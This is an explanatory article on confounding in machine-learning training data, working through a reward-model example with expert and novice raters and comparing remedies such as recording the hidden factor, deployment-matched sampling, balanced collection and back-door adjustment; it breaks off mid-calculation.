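# Reducing confounding in training data: recording the hidden factor, sampling deployment inputs, and balancing collection

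## What is confounding in training data, and why does more data not remove it?

Training data is confounded when something that a machine-learning model never receives influences both the inputs it learns from and the labels it learns to predict. The model then learns an association that is partly due to this hidden factor. In medicine, for example, if doctors give a new drug mainly to their healthier patients, the drug looks better than it is, because health affects both who takes it and who recovers. Machine-learning developers tend to miss the problem at first because they usually test a model on data from the same source as the training data. It appears in deployment, when people use the model under conditions where the association no longer holds. An association that holds in the training data but breaks when conditions change is called a spurious correlation.

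### An example with experts and novices

Suppose a company wants to build a reward model for a chatbot. A reward model learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs. Raters read one answer at a time and either approve it or not. The *input*, X, is the answer, which we assume is either detailed or plain. The *label*, Y, is the rater's approval. Half of the raters are experts and half are novices, but the company does not give the reward model this information, so expertise is the *hidden factor* (or confounder), Z. Expertise influences the label because only experts like detail. It also influences the input because the software that assigns answers to raters sends detailed ones mostly to experts. An expert sees a detailed answer 80% of the time, and a novice 20% of the time.

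| Answer | Approval by experts | Approval by novices | Average in the data | Average if every rater got this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Detail raises an expert's approval by 0.2 and lowers a novice's by 0.2, so with equal numbers of each it has no effect on average. The ratings suggest otherwise. Four out of five detailed answers went to experts, so the approval rate among detailed answers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. For plain answers it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. Both sums are cases of one identity:

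P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

The approval rate for a kind of answer is the average of the experts' rate and the novices' rate, weighted by how many of each saw that kind of answer. A reward model that fits the ratings well will therefore score detailed answers 0.24 higher.

The company needs to know something else, namely how much approval the chatbot would get if it gave everyone detailed answers. This is the *interventional prediction*, P(y | do(x)), the label to expect when someone sets the input from outside and the usual process no longer produces it. If expertise is the only confounder, then

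P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

which comes to 0.60 for both kinds of answer. The approval rates inside the sum are the same as before. Only the weights differ: the share of experts among all raters replaces the share of experts among those who happened to see that kind of answer.

The second formula needs *overlap* (also called positivity), which means that every relevant kind of input must sometimes occur with every value of the hidden factor. If the software had sent detailed answers only to experts and plain ones only to novices, the company would have no expert ratings of plain answers. Average approval of plain answers across all raters could then be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, even if the company had recorded who was an expert.

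The figure of 0.78 predicts the next rating well as long as the software assigns work in the same way. Once the company trains its chatbot to score well and the chatbot gives detailed answers to everyone, approval of them falls to 0.60. If a software update reversed the shares, so that novices saw most of the detailed answers, approval would be 0.42 for detailed answers and 0.66 for plain ones, and the reward model would wrongly rank plain answers higher.

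More ratings of the same sort do not remove the confounding. They only bring the estimated approval rates closer to 0.78 and 0.54. The standard error of each rate is roughly 0.015 with 1,000 ratings of each kind of answer, and roughly 0.0015 with 100,000. A better learning algorithm would not help either if it used the same ratings. Suppose that at a second company, experts and novices both approve detailed answers at a rate of 0.78 and plain ones at 0.54. Detail really does raise approval by 0.24 there, but the pairs of answers and approvals have the same distribution as the first company's, so no algorithm could distinguish the two companies from the pairs alone.

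### Hidden factors and misleading features

Discussions of spurious correlation often conflate this case with a milder one, in which the input contains both a misleading feature and the information needed for a better rule. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a green field may come to rely on the grass. But the cow is in the picture too, so with enough photographs of cows in other places, such as beaches, the classifier can learn to recognise the animal. The reward model has no such rule to learn, because nothing in an answer shows that the rater is a novice. When a novice rejects a detailed answer, the rating just slightly lowers the average for detailed answers.

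Imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations, provides examples of both. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) pointed out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. A driving model that can see the car's brake light may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light and braking nearly always occur together. The extra information here is an additional input, not additional examples, and it causes the same kind of problem as in the grass-and-cow example.

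A hidden factor and a misleading feature can also occur together. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated an ant-like robot that has to find its way through a maze. The expert that supplies the demonstrations observes the robot's orientation, but the imitator does not. The imitator does get a compass, the misleading feature, which has no effect on anything else. The compass reading depends on the orientation and on the wind, the hidden factor, which the imitator cannot observe. In the paper's example, the imitator learns that the expert turns right when the compass points east, although an eastward gust causes both. When the wind pattern changes, the imitator steers into walls.

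Imitation methods that ignored causal structure had success rates near zero in these tests. The two methods that Tagor and colleagues propose, which leave out inputs like the compass, reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, but they relied on a causal diagram to determine which inputs to leave out. This approach doesn't help the company with the chatbot, because it would have to leave out the amount of detail, which is what it wants to score.

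### The argument against relying on scale

In 2022 the machine-learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that, because of confounding, even a diverse dataset with examples from every place where a model will work would not protect it against surprises. Their argument concerned the idea that ever larger networks, trained on ever larger fixed datasets, would provide the foundation for generally competent AI. Such training follows empirical risk minimisation, which means adjusting the model until its average error on the available examples is as low as possible.

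In their example X is whether a person wears shorts, Y is whether the person buys ice cream, and Z, which the model does not observe, is whether the sun is out. Someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 90% when it is sunny and 25% when it is not. They wrote the prediction for a person in shorts as

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.90 · P(Z=1) + 0.25 · P(Z=0)

so that it depends on the climate of the place where the data came from. By this formula a town with sun on 80% of days yields 77%, and a town with sun on 20% of days yields 38%. Pool equal amounts of data from both and the model learns about 58%, which is wrong in each. Including the deployment town in the pool does not settle the matter even with unlimited data, since the other towns still shift the average. Kirk and Krueger saw two ways out. Either the training data match deployment in how often the hidden factor takes each value, or the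 examples carry labels for their source, so that the model can learn a separate prediction for each place without ever observing the weather.

Their formula is slightly off. It weights the sunny and cloudy cases by P(Z), the share of sunny days among all days. The exact weight is P(Z | X=1), the share of sunny days among days when the person wore shorts, because those are the days the model learns from. The two weights agree only when X and Z are independent, meaning the person wears shorts equally often on sunny and cloudy days, and then there is no confounding. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and the person wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. Then eight out of nine shorts days are sunny, and the person buys ice cream on about 83% of shorts days. The formula with P(Z) gives 57.5%, which is the interventional prediction, the rate we would expect if a coin flip decided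 whether the person wore shorts.

The conclusion still holds after the correction, but matching now has a stricter condition, which is that inputs and hidden factors must occur *together* in the same way in deployment as in training. Kirk and Krueger asked only for a deployment location as sunny as the average training location. Two equally sunny towns can still differ in when people put on shorts, and a model trained in one will then be wrong in the other. Kirk and Krueger's point about climate holds even without confounding. If everyone chose their clothes by coin flip, the ice cream rate among people in shorts would still be higher in the sunnier town.

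A model that only forecasts ice cream sales can rely on how many people are wearing shorts, as long as the climate and local habits don't change. But a model that acts creates situations that its training data did not contain. If it tries to sell ice cream by getting people into shorts, it will fail. Kirk and Krueger thought that wearing shorts has a weak and possibly negative effect on sales, since a person in shorts is cooler. The chatbot that gives everyone detailed answers is making the same mistake. Kirk and Krueger left open whether further training after the main run could repair it, and called for experiments on whether large models are in fact confused in this way and whether the confusion decreases as models get larger.

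If this is right, fixing confounding requires a developer to change which data they collect. They could record the hidden factor, collect data on the inputs seen in deployment, or balance collection so that inputs are less predictive of the hidden factor.

### Objections

Critics replied that a large network can infer that an unrecorded factor lies behind shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he could not observe. For a language model, the hidden factor might be the website a passage came from or the memory limit of the machine a piece of code was written for, and the text often contains clues to such factors. Kirk and Krueger answered that a model trained on fixed data can hypothesise these factors but cannot find out which are real, or what values they take, without source labels or data from interventions. They noted that Mendel was able to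 intervene.

The objection seems right to the extent that the input carries traces of the hidden factor, but even a fairly good trace can leave a large error. Suppose the reward model also receives the rater's question as input, and the question's wording correctly identifies experts and novices nine times out of ten, whatever kind of answer follows. When the wording suggests a novice, the model will predict approval of 0.48 for a detailed answer and 0.51 for a plain one, while the interventional predictions for the same raters are 0.36 and 0.52. The error arises because detailed answers go mostly to experts, so about three in ten of the apparent novices who saw one are really experts.

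Another objection is that large models can learn about causation from text written by people, which is full of causal discussion, from folk explanations to papers on statistical method. To predict such text well, a model has to absorb both general principles and many facts about what causes what. Most people also learned their science from books. Kirk and Krueger accepted that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causality, but they doubted, without ruling it out, that a reasonable amount of scaling would make such reasoning robust.

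An early test gave them partial support. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) tested how well fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, could infer causal relations from other kinds of statement. Larger models became better than chance at inferring from a negative counterfactual that no causal link exists. They stayed at chance when a positive counterfactual implied that a link does exist, and size made no significant difference to what they inferred from order in time or closeness in space. These models are old, and stronger ones may well do better. The paper also concerns only reasoning skill, which is just part of what the objection requires. A model that understood confounding perfectly could see that 0.78 and 0.54 might mislead, but to reach 0.60 it would need facts from outside the ratings, such as how the software assigns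 the work and how much experts like detail. Pretraining may sometimes supply such facts, but it is unlikely to include a company's routing rule.

Some critics also expected larger models to be less confused because they compress their data better. They argued that a shallow pattern such as "shorts go with ice cream" compresses poorly once the model has also been trained on a lot of text about sunshine, so training should eventually replace it with the true structure. This is plausible when the data includes the sun elsewhere. But the true and false accounts of the two companies with identical ratings compress those ratings equally well.

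### What tests of scale have found

One critic complained that empirical risk minimisation cannot remove even the spurious correlations that have counterexamples in the training data. The reply was that more data and computing power could probably fix most such cases, and that the argument was about the cases they could not fix. Recent experiments mainly concern the cases that were supposed to be fixable, and their results disagree.

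The most favourable result comes from Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, who trained models to play video games by copying human players. Each model received the images on the screen and the player's previous actions. Because players tend to repeat what they just did, a model can predict the next key press fairly well without using the screen. The researchers trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. They then replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the action history unchanged, and measured how much the model's output changed. It changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, except when data were very scarce (about 30 million frames). Yue and colleagues suggest that scaling up model size and the amount and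 diversity of data may be a practical answer to causal confusion in this kind of training. However, their score measures reliance on the screen rather than correct play, and it kept rising even in models that had begun to overfit. The more important limitation is that what the player was reacting to was always visible on the screen, so the result does not show that more data helps when the confounding factor is unrecorded.

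Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found no such benefit. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and controlled how strongly surnames were tied to those attributes. They then trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about some of these people, and taught them to reply "I don't know" when asked about people who weren't in the texts. As the tie between surname and attribute grew stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about the people they had read about and said "I don't know" less often when asked about the others, and larger models did no better.

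The two results may be compatible. In the games, the screen nearly always allows a better prediction than repeating the previous action does, so a model that relies on the true cause also has lower training error. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model has only a stranger's name to go on, so guessing from the surname is the best prediction it can make. The stranger's case is therefore similar to that of a hidden factor, even though the surname is part of the input.

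Models with well over a billion parameters also rely on misleading features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports tests of 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns in questions about images. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with unseen patterns but somewhat reduced overall performance. The paper attributes the improvement to different data rather than size.

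Evidence on reward models is older and harder to interpret. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a study of three robot tasks in which models that learned from human preferences failed to identify the true reward "even with large numbers of pairwise preferences". The study could have supported Kirk and Krueger's argument, but they did not rely on it because they considered its data limited and thought the failures might have come simply from learning a hard task without pretraining.

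None of these experiments increased the size of a model or dataset while keeping a hidden factor, such as the raters' expertise, out of the input. Tagor and colleagues left the wind out of the input, but they compared training methods and did not vary scale. For that case, the identity and the example of the two indistinguishable companies are still a better basis for conclusions than any measured trend.

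More data did help in one other study, *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), which found that accuracy rose consistently with the number of training questions generated from artificial causal systems. The questions were about what would happen after an intervention, or what would have happened had something been different, and the simulator could supply the true answer each time. Each added example therefore carried information about interventions, which the company's ratings lack however many it collects.

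## What does each of the three remedies change?

A reward model that receives only answers and approvals learns the left side of the identity from the chatbot example:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

Each remedy either makes the groups' separate approval rates, P(y | x, z), available or changes the mix of groups that saw the answer, P(z | x).

Recording the hidden factor makes P(y | x, z) available. If the company stores each rater's expertise along with the rating, and the records are accurate, the model can learn all four approval rates, one for each combination of rater group and kind of answer. The company can then decide how to weight them.

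Deployment-matched data changes P(z | x). The company collects new ratings under the conditions in which people will use the chatbot, so that each kind of answer reaches the same mix of experts and novices in training as in deployment. The model still learns a single average rating for each kind of answer and learns nothing about expertise, but the average now weights experts and novices in the proportions found in deployment.

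Balanced collection changes P(z | x) too, but makes it equal to P(z), the share of experts and novices among all raters. The company shows detailed and plain answers to experts and novices equally often, and then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z) = P(y | do(x))

so that ordinary training produces the interventional prediction. If the company goes only part of the way, and experts rate 60% of the detailed answers and 40% of the plain ones, the model learns 0.66 and 0.58.

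Matching only the inputs to deployment does not help. If the company reweights its old ratings so that detailed answers are as common in training as in deployment, P(x) changes, but P(x) does not appear in the identity, so the model still predicts 0.78. Tagor and colleagues make the same point about imitation learning. Methods that protect an imitator against unfamiliar situations assume that the expert's behaviour for a given observation stays the same. In their one-step example, the wind picks up in deployment but creates no unfamiliar situations, and every method in the class they analysed returned the same policy as plain copying.

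### Three deployments

The right remedy depends on how people will use the chatbot. Suppose the company is considering three deployments, and neither experts' nor novices' tastes change from one to another. In deployment A, half of the users are experts, and each group gets detailed answers as often as it did in the ratings. In deployment B, the chatbot sets the level of detail regardless of the user. Deployment C is like B, except that only one user in five is an expert.

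| Deployment | Experts among users who get detailed answers | Experts among users who get plain answers | Approval of detailed answers | Approval of plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The figures for B and C are both interventional predictions. They differ because P(y | do(x)) averages over a population, and the two populations differ. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) distinguishes this from confounding. Even if the answers people rate are chosen at random, people with different tastes still respond differently, and an average can hide what each group wants.

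The next table shows how far off a model's predictions would be if the company trained it on one dataset and used it in each deployment. Each cell gives predicted minus actual approval, first for detailed answers and then for plain ones.

| Training data | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0 / 0 | +0.18 / −0.06 | +0.36 / 0 |
| Balanced ratings, half from experts | −0.18 / +0.06 | 0 / 0 | +0.18 / +0.06 |
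| Ratings collected in C | −0.36 / 0 | −0.18 / −0.06 | 0 / 0 |

The original ratings are already deployment-matched for A, and they suit only A. A model trained on them would score detailed answers 0.24 higher than plain ones in C, although users in C approve plain answers more often. Its score for plain answers is right in C only because experts happened to rate 20% of the plain answers in the original data. The balanced ratings suit only B. In C, they would give the company no reason to prefer either kind of answer, although plain answers would earn 0.12 more approval. Ratings collected in C suit only C.

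Recording expertise can work for all three deployments. If users' expertise is known in deployment, the model uses the four approval rates directly. Otherwise, the company needs to know the mix of experts and novices who will get each kind of answer. In B and C, this mix is the share of experts among users, which the company could estimate from a customer survey without collecting new ratings. In A, the company also needs to know how often each group gets detailed answers. *Counterfactual Normalization (2018)* describes a similar situation in medicine, where prescription policies differ between environments. A model can adjust for the difference if the data include the factor that prescriptions depend on.

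Even with perfect records, using the wrong weights brings the error back. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides software for testing text classifiers whose training texts come from several sources, such as two hospitals. One of its methods, back-door adjustment, learns a prediction for each source and then averages the predictions, weighting each by its source's share of the training data. For the company, this method would predict 0.60 for both kinds of answer everywhere, which is right in B and wrong in A and C.

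P(z | x) can also change when the mix of users changes, even if the software stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which only the distribution of the hidden factor changes, while inputs and labels relate to it as before. Suppose the share of experts in A falls to one in five, and each group still gets detailed answers as often as before. Experts then receive half of the detailed answers and one in 17 of the plain ones, and approval is 0.60 for detailed answers and 0.51 for plain ones. None of the three datasets in the table predicts both figures, but the four recorded approval rates do once the company updates the weights.

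### Confounding is harmful relative to a use

If the company only wants to forecast approval in deployment A, it has no reason to remove the confounding. Whether a user gets a detailed answer gives information about what kind of user they are, and a model trained on the original ratings can use that information. Balancing would make the forecasts worse, raising the mean squared error from 0.210 to 0.228 when approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0.

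Kirk and Krueger accepted the same trade-off in their ice cream example. They wrote that a correct causal model might not predict very well but would be a better guide to decisions.

Reddy and colleagues give some evidence that this trade-off matters in practice. They compared five training methods on real tabular datasets, for tasks such as predicting hospital readmission or who receives food stamps. On average, each method was more accurate in new environments when it used every available variable than when it used only those conservatively judged to be causes of the outcome. For XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, accuracy was 77.0% with all variables and 69.9% with only the causal ones. However, three of the five methods did slightly better with the causal and arguably causal variables than with the full set. Dropping variables also differs from balancing collection,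 although both can make forecasts less accurate by removing information about a hidden factor.

The opposite risk is that the old link disappears. Tan and colleagues tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018, on three datasets that each combined texts from two sources. They arranged the training data so that positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other. In the test data, they varied this link between source and label from even stronger to strongly reversed. Accuracy on whichever group of texts the classifier handled worst fell almost in a straight line as the link weakened and then reversed. The strength of the link accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in this accuracy.

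This accuracy averaged 0.57 when the link was as strong as in training but reversed. It rose to 0.65 when Tan and colleagues discarded training texts until positive labels were equally common in both sources. Most of the more elaborate training methods they tried improved accuracy little or not at all. This is only indirect evidence about the chatbot, because they balanced labels across sources and the company would balance inputs across raters. The gain also comes from a test with the link reversed, where removing the link should help most.

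### When observed and interventional predictions coincide

Balancing works in the example because expertise is the only confounder. More generally, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that together guarantee that the observed prediction P(y | x) equals the interventional one. To state them, let Y(x) be the approval a rater *would* give to an answer of kind x, whether or not the rater saw one. The conditions are:

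- **Consistency.** If a rater saw an answer of kind x, the approval in the data is Y(x).
- **No unobserved confounding.** Y(x) is independent of which kind of answer the rater saw.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of answer has some chance of reaching a rater.

The proof takes two steps:

E[Y(x)] = E[Y(x) | X = x] = E[Y | X = x]

The left side is what the average approval would be if every rater saw an answer of kind x. The first equality holds because, without confounding, the raters who did see such an answer have the same average Y(x) as all raters, and overlap ensures that such raters exist. The second follows from consistency, because for those raters Y(x) is the approval in the data. Since approval is 1 or 0, the left side is P(y | do(x)) and the right side is P(y | x), where y stands for approval.

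The company's original ratings violate the first equality because, for detailed answers, the left side is 0.60 and the middle is 0.78. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe how this can happen without any routing software. If medical experts write their own questions, they tend to ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. The condition therefore depends on who rates which texts, so a company cannot check it by reading the texts.

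If the data include the hidden factor, the same proof works within each group:

E[Y(x) | Z = z] = E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

Averaging over the groups with weights P(z) then gives the interventional prediction. The independence condition is weaker here because it only has to hold separately among experts and among novices, but the overlap condition is stricter because it must hold within each group. Balancing on expertise would leave the first equality false if, for example, raters' age also influenced both what they saw and what they liked. Random assignment removes this problem for every such factor, including unknown ones.

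Overlap is unrealistic if every possible text counts as a separate input, because most texts never occur in the data and those that do often have just one rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two other conditions. First, the ratings must depend on the text only through a limited set of features, such as topic and level of detail. Second, every combination of these features must occur. The chatbot example reduces each answer to one feature, whether it is detailed or plain. This approach works only if the features include everything that influences approval. If detailed answers are also more accurate and accuracy is not among the features, the model's estimate of how much detail raises approval will include the effect of accuracy.

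These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker ones may be enough, particularly when data come from several environments.

### What has to stay the same

The conditions above concern the population that supplied the data. To use the results in another deployment, as in the table with A, B and C, the company also has to assume that P(y | x, z) does not change. This assumption is reasonable when the input influences the label, as when a rater reads an answer and then judges it, but less so when the label influences the input.

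Tan and colleagues describe such a case, in which a classifier detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site first sends notes selected so that many contain such mentions, and later sends ordinary notes. Suppose an acronym appears in 60% of the notes that mention substance abuse and in 10% of the others. When half of the site's notes mention substance abuse, a note with the acronym has an 86% probability of mentioning it. When only one in ten does, the probability is 40%. P(y | x, z) has changed even though the site is the same and the model has the site as an input, so a model trained on the earlier notes will overestimate this probability in the later ones.

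Balancing has a similar limit. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases (2020)* analyses a linear model in which the label and a confounder C both influence the input, X = aY + bC + noise. Removing the association between Y and C from the training data keeps it from distorting the learned coefficient. But the model's squared error in deployment also depends on how X and Y vary together there:

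Cov(X, Y) = a · Var(Y) + b · Cov(C, Y)

The last term is the association that changes between deployments, so the error changes with it even though the training data were unconfounded. The paper's remedy is to also remove the confounder's influence from the test inputs, which made performance more stable than adjusting the training data alone.

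## When can the hidden factor be recorded, and what does recording it gain?

The software that sends detailed answers mostly to experts must base that choice on something, perhaps a job title in the rater's profile. The company may therefore already have its hidden factor, or something close to it, in a database it never connected to the reward model. In other cases, it would have to ask raters about the factor or estimate it, and might first have to realise that the factor matters.

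### Where the record can come from

Developers sometimes drop a recorded factor without realising that this creates confounding. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*. A system that chooses what to show each user starts by picking items at random. Its developers train a model to predict clicks from the item and one user feature, say age, and the system then uses those predictions to choose items. They later add a second feature, say income, and clicks increase. Then they decide that income isn't worth the engineering effort and go back to training on age alone. Training on age alone worked before, but the latest log comes from a system that used income to choose items, so income now influences both the item and the click, and the model no longer receives it.

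In a simulation of this story with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell on the first day without the second feature. It recovered the next day because the developers trained only on the previous day's log, which came from a system that ignored the feature. The problem lasts longer in an A/B test, where some users get the version with the feature and others get the version without it. If the developers train both versions on the combined log, the simpler version stays confounded until the test ends. Training each version on its own log solves this but leaves less data for each. Merkov and colleagues rely on simulations, so they do not establish how common the problem is in real systems.

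Their analysis implies that a factor can safely be left out if it wasn't used to choose the inputs. The company should therefore find out which variables its routing software uses, and record at least those.

Dates are also in many logs but rarely among a model's inputs. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, found that on a Stack Exchange forum for academics, answers posted on Mondays got higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because the site is busier early in the week. To test whether a language model would pick this up, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of the Monday answers. A model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers. A model trained on pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one used it in 21.2%. The greeting is artificial, but the result shows that training on scores can amplify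 a trace that a hidden factor leaves in the text.

If no log contains the factor, the company can often ask raters about it. It needs to ask each rater about their expertise only once, because the answer applies to all of that person's ratings. Other factors, such as the rater's purpose, change from one rating to the next. A rater may like a plain answer when checking a fact and dislike a similar one when trying to learn a subject. Only the rater knows their purpose, so the company has to collect it with each rating, for example by asking for reasons.

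Some factors are too private or expensive to record for everyone, but recording them for a sample may be enough to check how much they matter. Suppose the company knows the rater's expertise for just 1,000 ratings. After correcting for expertise, it could estimate the difference in approval between detailed and plain answers with a standard error of about 0.036, which is small enough to distinguish the true difference of zero from the apparent 0.24.

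Even if nobody has thought of the hidden factor, the company can attach an anonymous rater number to each rating and compare each rater's approval of detailed answers with the same rater's approval of plain ones. The difference averages +0.2 among experts and −0.2 among novices, so it is zero overall, and the company can find that overall average without suspecting that expertise matters. The comparison also controls for age, native language and anything else that stays the same for a given rater. But it misses factors that vary between ratings, and it needs many ratings per person, because an expert who rates 50 answers sees only about ten plain ones.

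### Two uses of a record

The simplest way to use the rater's recorded expertise is to give it to the model as an additional input. If the company also knows each user's expertise in deployment, the chatbot can give experts detailed answers and novices plain ones, for an average approval of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Giving everyone the same kind of answer results in an average of only 0.60. Changing which raters see which answers cannot produce this gain by itself, because the model would still not distinguish experts from novices.

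Often the company will not know who is using the chatbot. It can then use *back-door adjustment*, the averaging method mentioned earlier, which has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict approval from the answer and the rater's expertise.
2. Calculate the shares of experts and novices among all raters, P(z).
3. For a new answer, predict approval twice, once as if the user were an expert and once as if the user were a novice.
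4. Average the two predictions, weighted by the shares from step 2.

For a detailed answer, this gives the interventional prediction of 0.60. The term "back door" comes from causal diagrams, which draw each influence as an arrow. It refers to the path that a confounder creates between input and label, which starts with an arrow pointing *into* the input.

### Factors available only in training

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, studied *runtime confounding*, in which the training data contain every confounder but the deployed model cannot use all of them. One of their examples is a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports the agency should investigate. The agency records the calls, but its software cannot process speech fast enough to use them in a risk score while the worker is deciding. The agency also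 has data on race, which may have influenced past decisions, but does not want to use it as an input.

Developers commonly leave such factors out of training as well, which brings the confounding back. Coston and colleagues note that guessing the missing factor from the other inputs does not help, because the guess contains no information beyond those inputs.

Their alternative also refines back-door adjustment. Suppose again that a question's wording correctly identifies experts and novices nine times out of ten. The average over all raters is too crude, because someone whose wording suggests a novice has only a 10% chance of being an expert. The right prediction weights the two groups by P(z | v), where v is the information the model has about the user, here the wording. In Coston and colleagues' *plug-in* method, the company first estimates the four approval rates from its records. It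 then labels every rating, including those of plain answers, with the rater's probability of approving a *detailed* answer, which is 0.9 for experts and 0.3 for novices. Finally, it trains a second model to predict these probabilities from the wording alone.

One in ten apparent novices is an expert, so the second model predicts 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 for them. The same calculation gives 0.52 for plain answers. Both match the interventional predictions given earlier, which a model trained without the records would not produce.

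A weakness of the plug-in method is that errors from the first stage carry over to the second. Coston and colleagues therefore prefer a *doubly robust* method. It also estimates π, the probability that a given rater gets a detailed answer, and uses the actual ratings to correct the first-stage prediction μ. For raters who saw a detailed answer, the number noted in the second stage becomes

μ + (Y − μ) / π

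and for all other raters it remains μ. Suppose the first stage wrongly put novices' approval of detailed answers at 0.5 instead of 0.3. One novice in five saw a detailed answer, and for these the correction averages (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.2 = −1. Averaged over all novices it is −0.2, which brings the estimate back to 0.3. The method is right on average if either μ or π is right. If both are somewhat wrong, the extra error depends on the product of the two errors, which is often small.

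Coston and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 500 variables, 100 of which were unavailable in deployment. The mean squared error was 16.6 when they left those variables out of training, 12.3 with the plug-in method and 11.1 with the doubly robust one. They also used more than 30,000 real calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether the agency would offer services to the family if it investigated the call. The error was 0.290 when they left race and the content of the call out of training, and 0.249 and 0.248 with the two methods that used them.

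The hotline result is less certain than the simulated one. Nobody knows what would have happened if the agency had investigated the calls it screened out, so Coston and colleagues had to estimate the errors with a similar adjustment. Their estimates are valid only if the data contain every confounder. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the approach from single predictions to prediction intervals and lists its untestable causal assumptions as a limitation.

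Recording a factor also does not always help. In simulations with random forests, which combine many decision trees, ignoring the unavailable factors worked best when confounding was weak, because the error from having too little data was larger than the error from confounding. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, recommends building all three kinds of model and comparing their estimated errors.

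### Early tests on text classifiers

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, seem to have been the first to use back-door adjustment to make text classifiers more robust. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier by current standards, which adds up a weight for each word in a text. To adjust for a confounder, they included it as an extra input alongside the words, and averaged over its values when classifying new texts.

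In their first test, Landeiro and Culotta used the tweets of 6,000 people to predict whether each person was in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They did not claim that words cause labels, as if using the word "subway" made someone a New Yorker. But if most of the New Yorkers in the training data are men, the classifier will treat words that men use more often as evidence of living in New York. Landeiro and Culotta varied this link between gender and city by choosing which people to include in the training and test data.

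When the link between gender and city differed greatly between the training and test data, a strong version of the adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. When the link stayed the same, the adjustment lowered accuracy by about two points. The strong version multiplied the gender input by ten. Because training penalised large weights, this made it easier for that input to account for the link with the city, and the weights of gender-related words shrank almost to zero.

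Researchers can also use the records to discard training examples until every combination of label and confounder is equally common. This worked as well as the strong adjustment on the Twitter data when the link changed a lot. Landeiro and Culotta also predicted whether film reviews were positive, with whether the film was a horror film as the confounder. There, balancing did about ten points worse than the other methods. Few of the reviews were positive reviews of horror films, so balancing discarded most of the data.

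Their third test shows that recording the confounder is not enough without overlap. They predicted from speeches whether Canadian members of parliament were Liberals or Conservatives, and the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. In the older parliament all Liberals were in government, and in the newer one all Conservatives were, so a model trained only on the older data could not separate the language of a party from the language of government. With five examples from the newer parliament added, discarding data beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. With 58 added, adjustment did better than discarding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same need for overlap in preference data.

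### When the record contains errors

All of this assumes that the records are right. Suppose the company guesses each rater's expertise from a profile, and the guess is right 80% of the time regardless of the answer or the rating. Among detailed answers rated by apparent experts, 94% of the raters are experts. Among those rated by apparent novices, half of the raters are still experts, because experts saw four times as many detailed answers as novices did. The model therefore learns approval rates for detailed answers of 0.865 for experts and 0.600 for novices, when the true rates are 0.9 and 0.3. Back-door adjustment averages the learned rates to 0.732. The same calculation gives 0.556 for plain answers, so about 0.18 of the original false gap of 0.24 remains.

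| Share of expertise labels that are right | False gap left after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Even labels that are right 95% of the time leave about a quarter of the gap. If the company knows the error rate, however, it can remove the rest. Expert labels appear on 68% of the ratings of detailed answers. With one label in five wrong, this implies that experts gave 80% of those ratings. The company can then calculate how many real experts are behind each label and solve two equations for the true approval rates *a* and *b* of experts and novices:

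0.941a + 0.059b = 0.865

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.600

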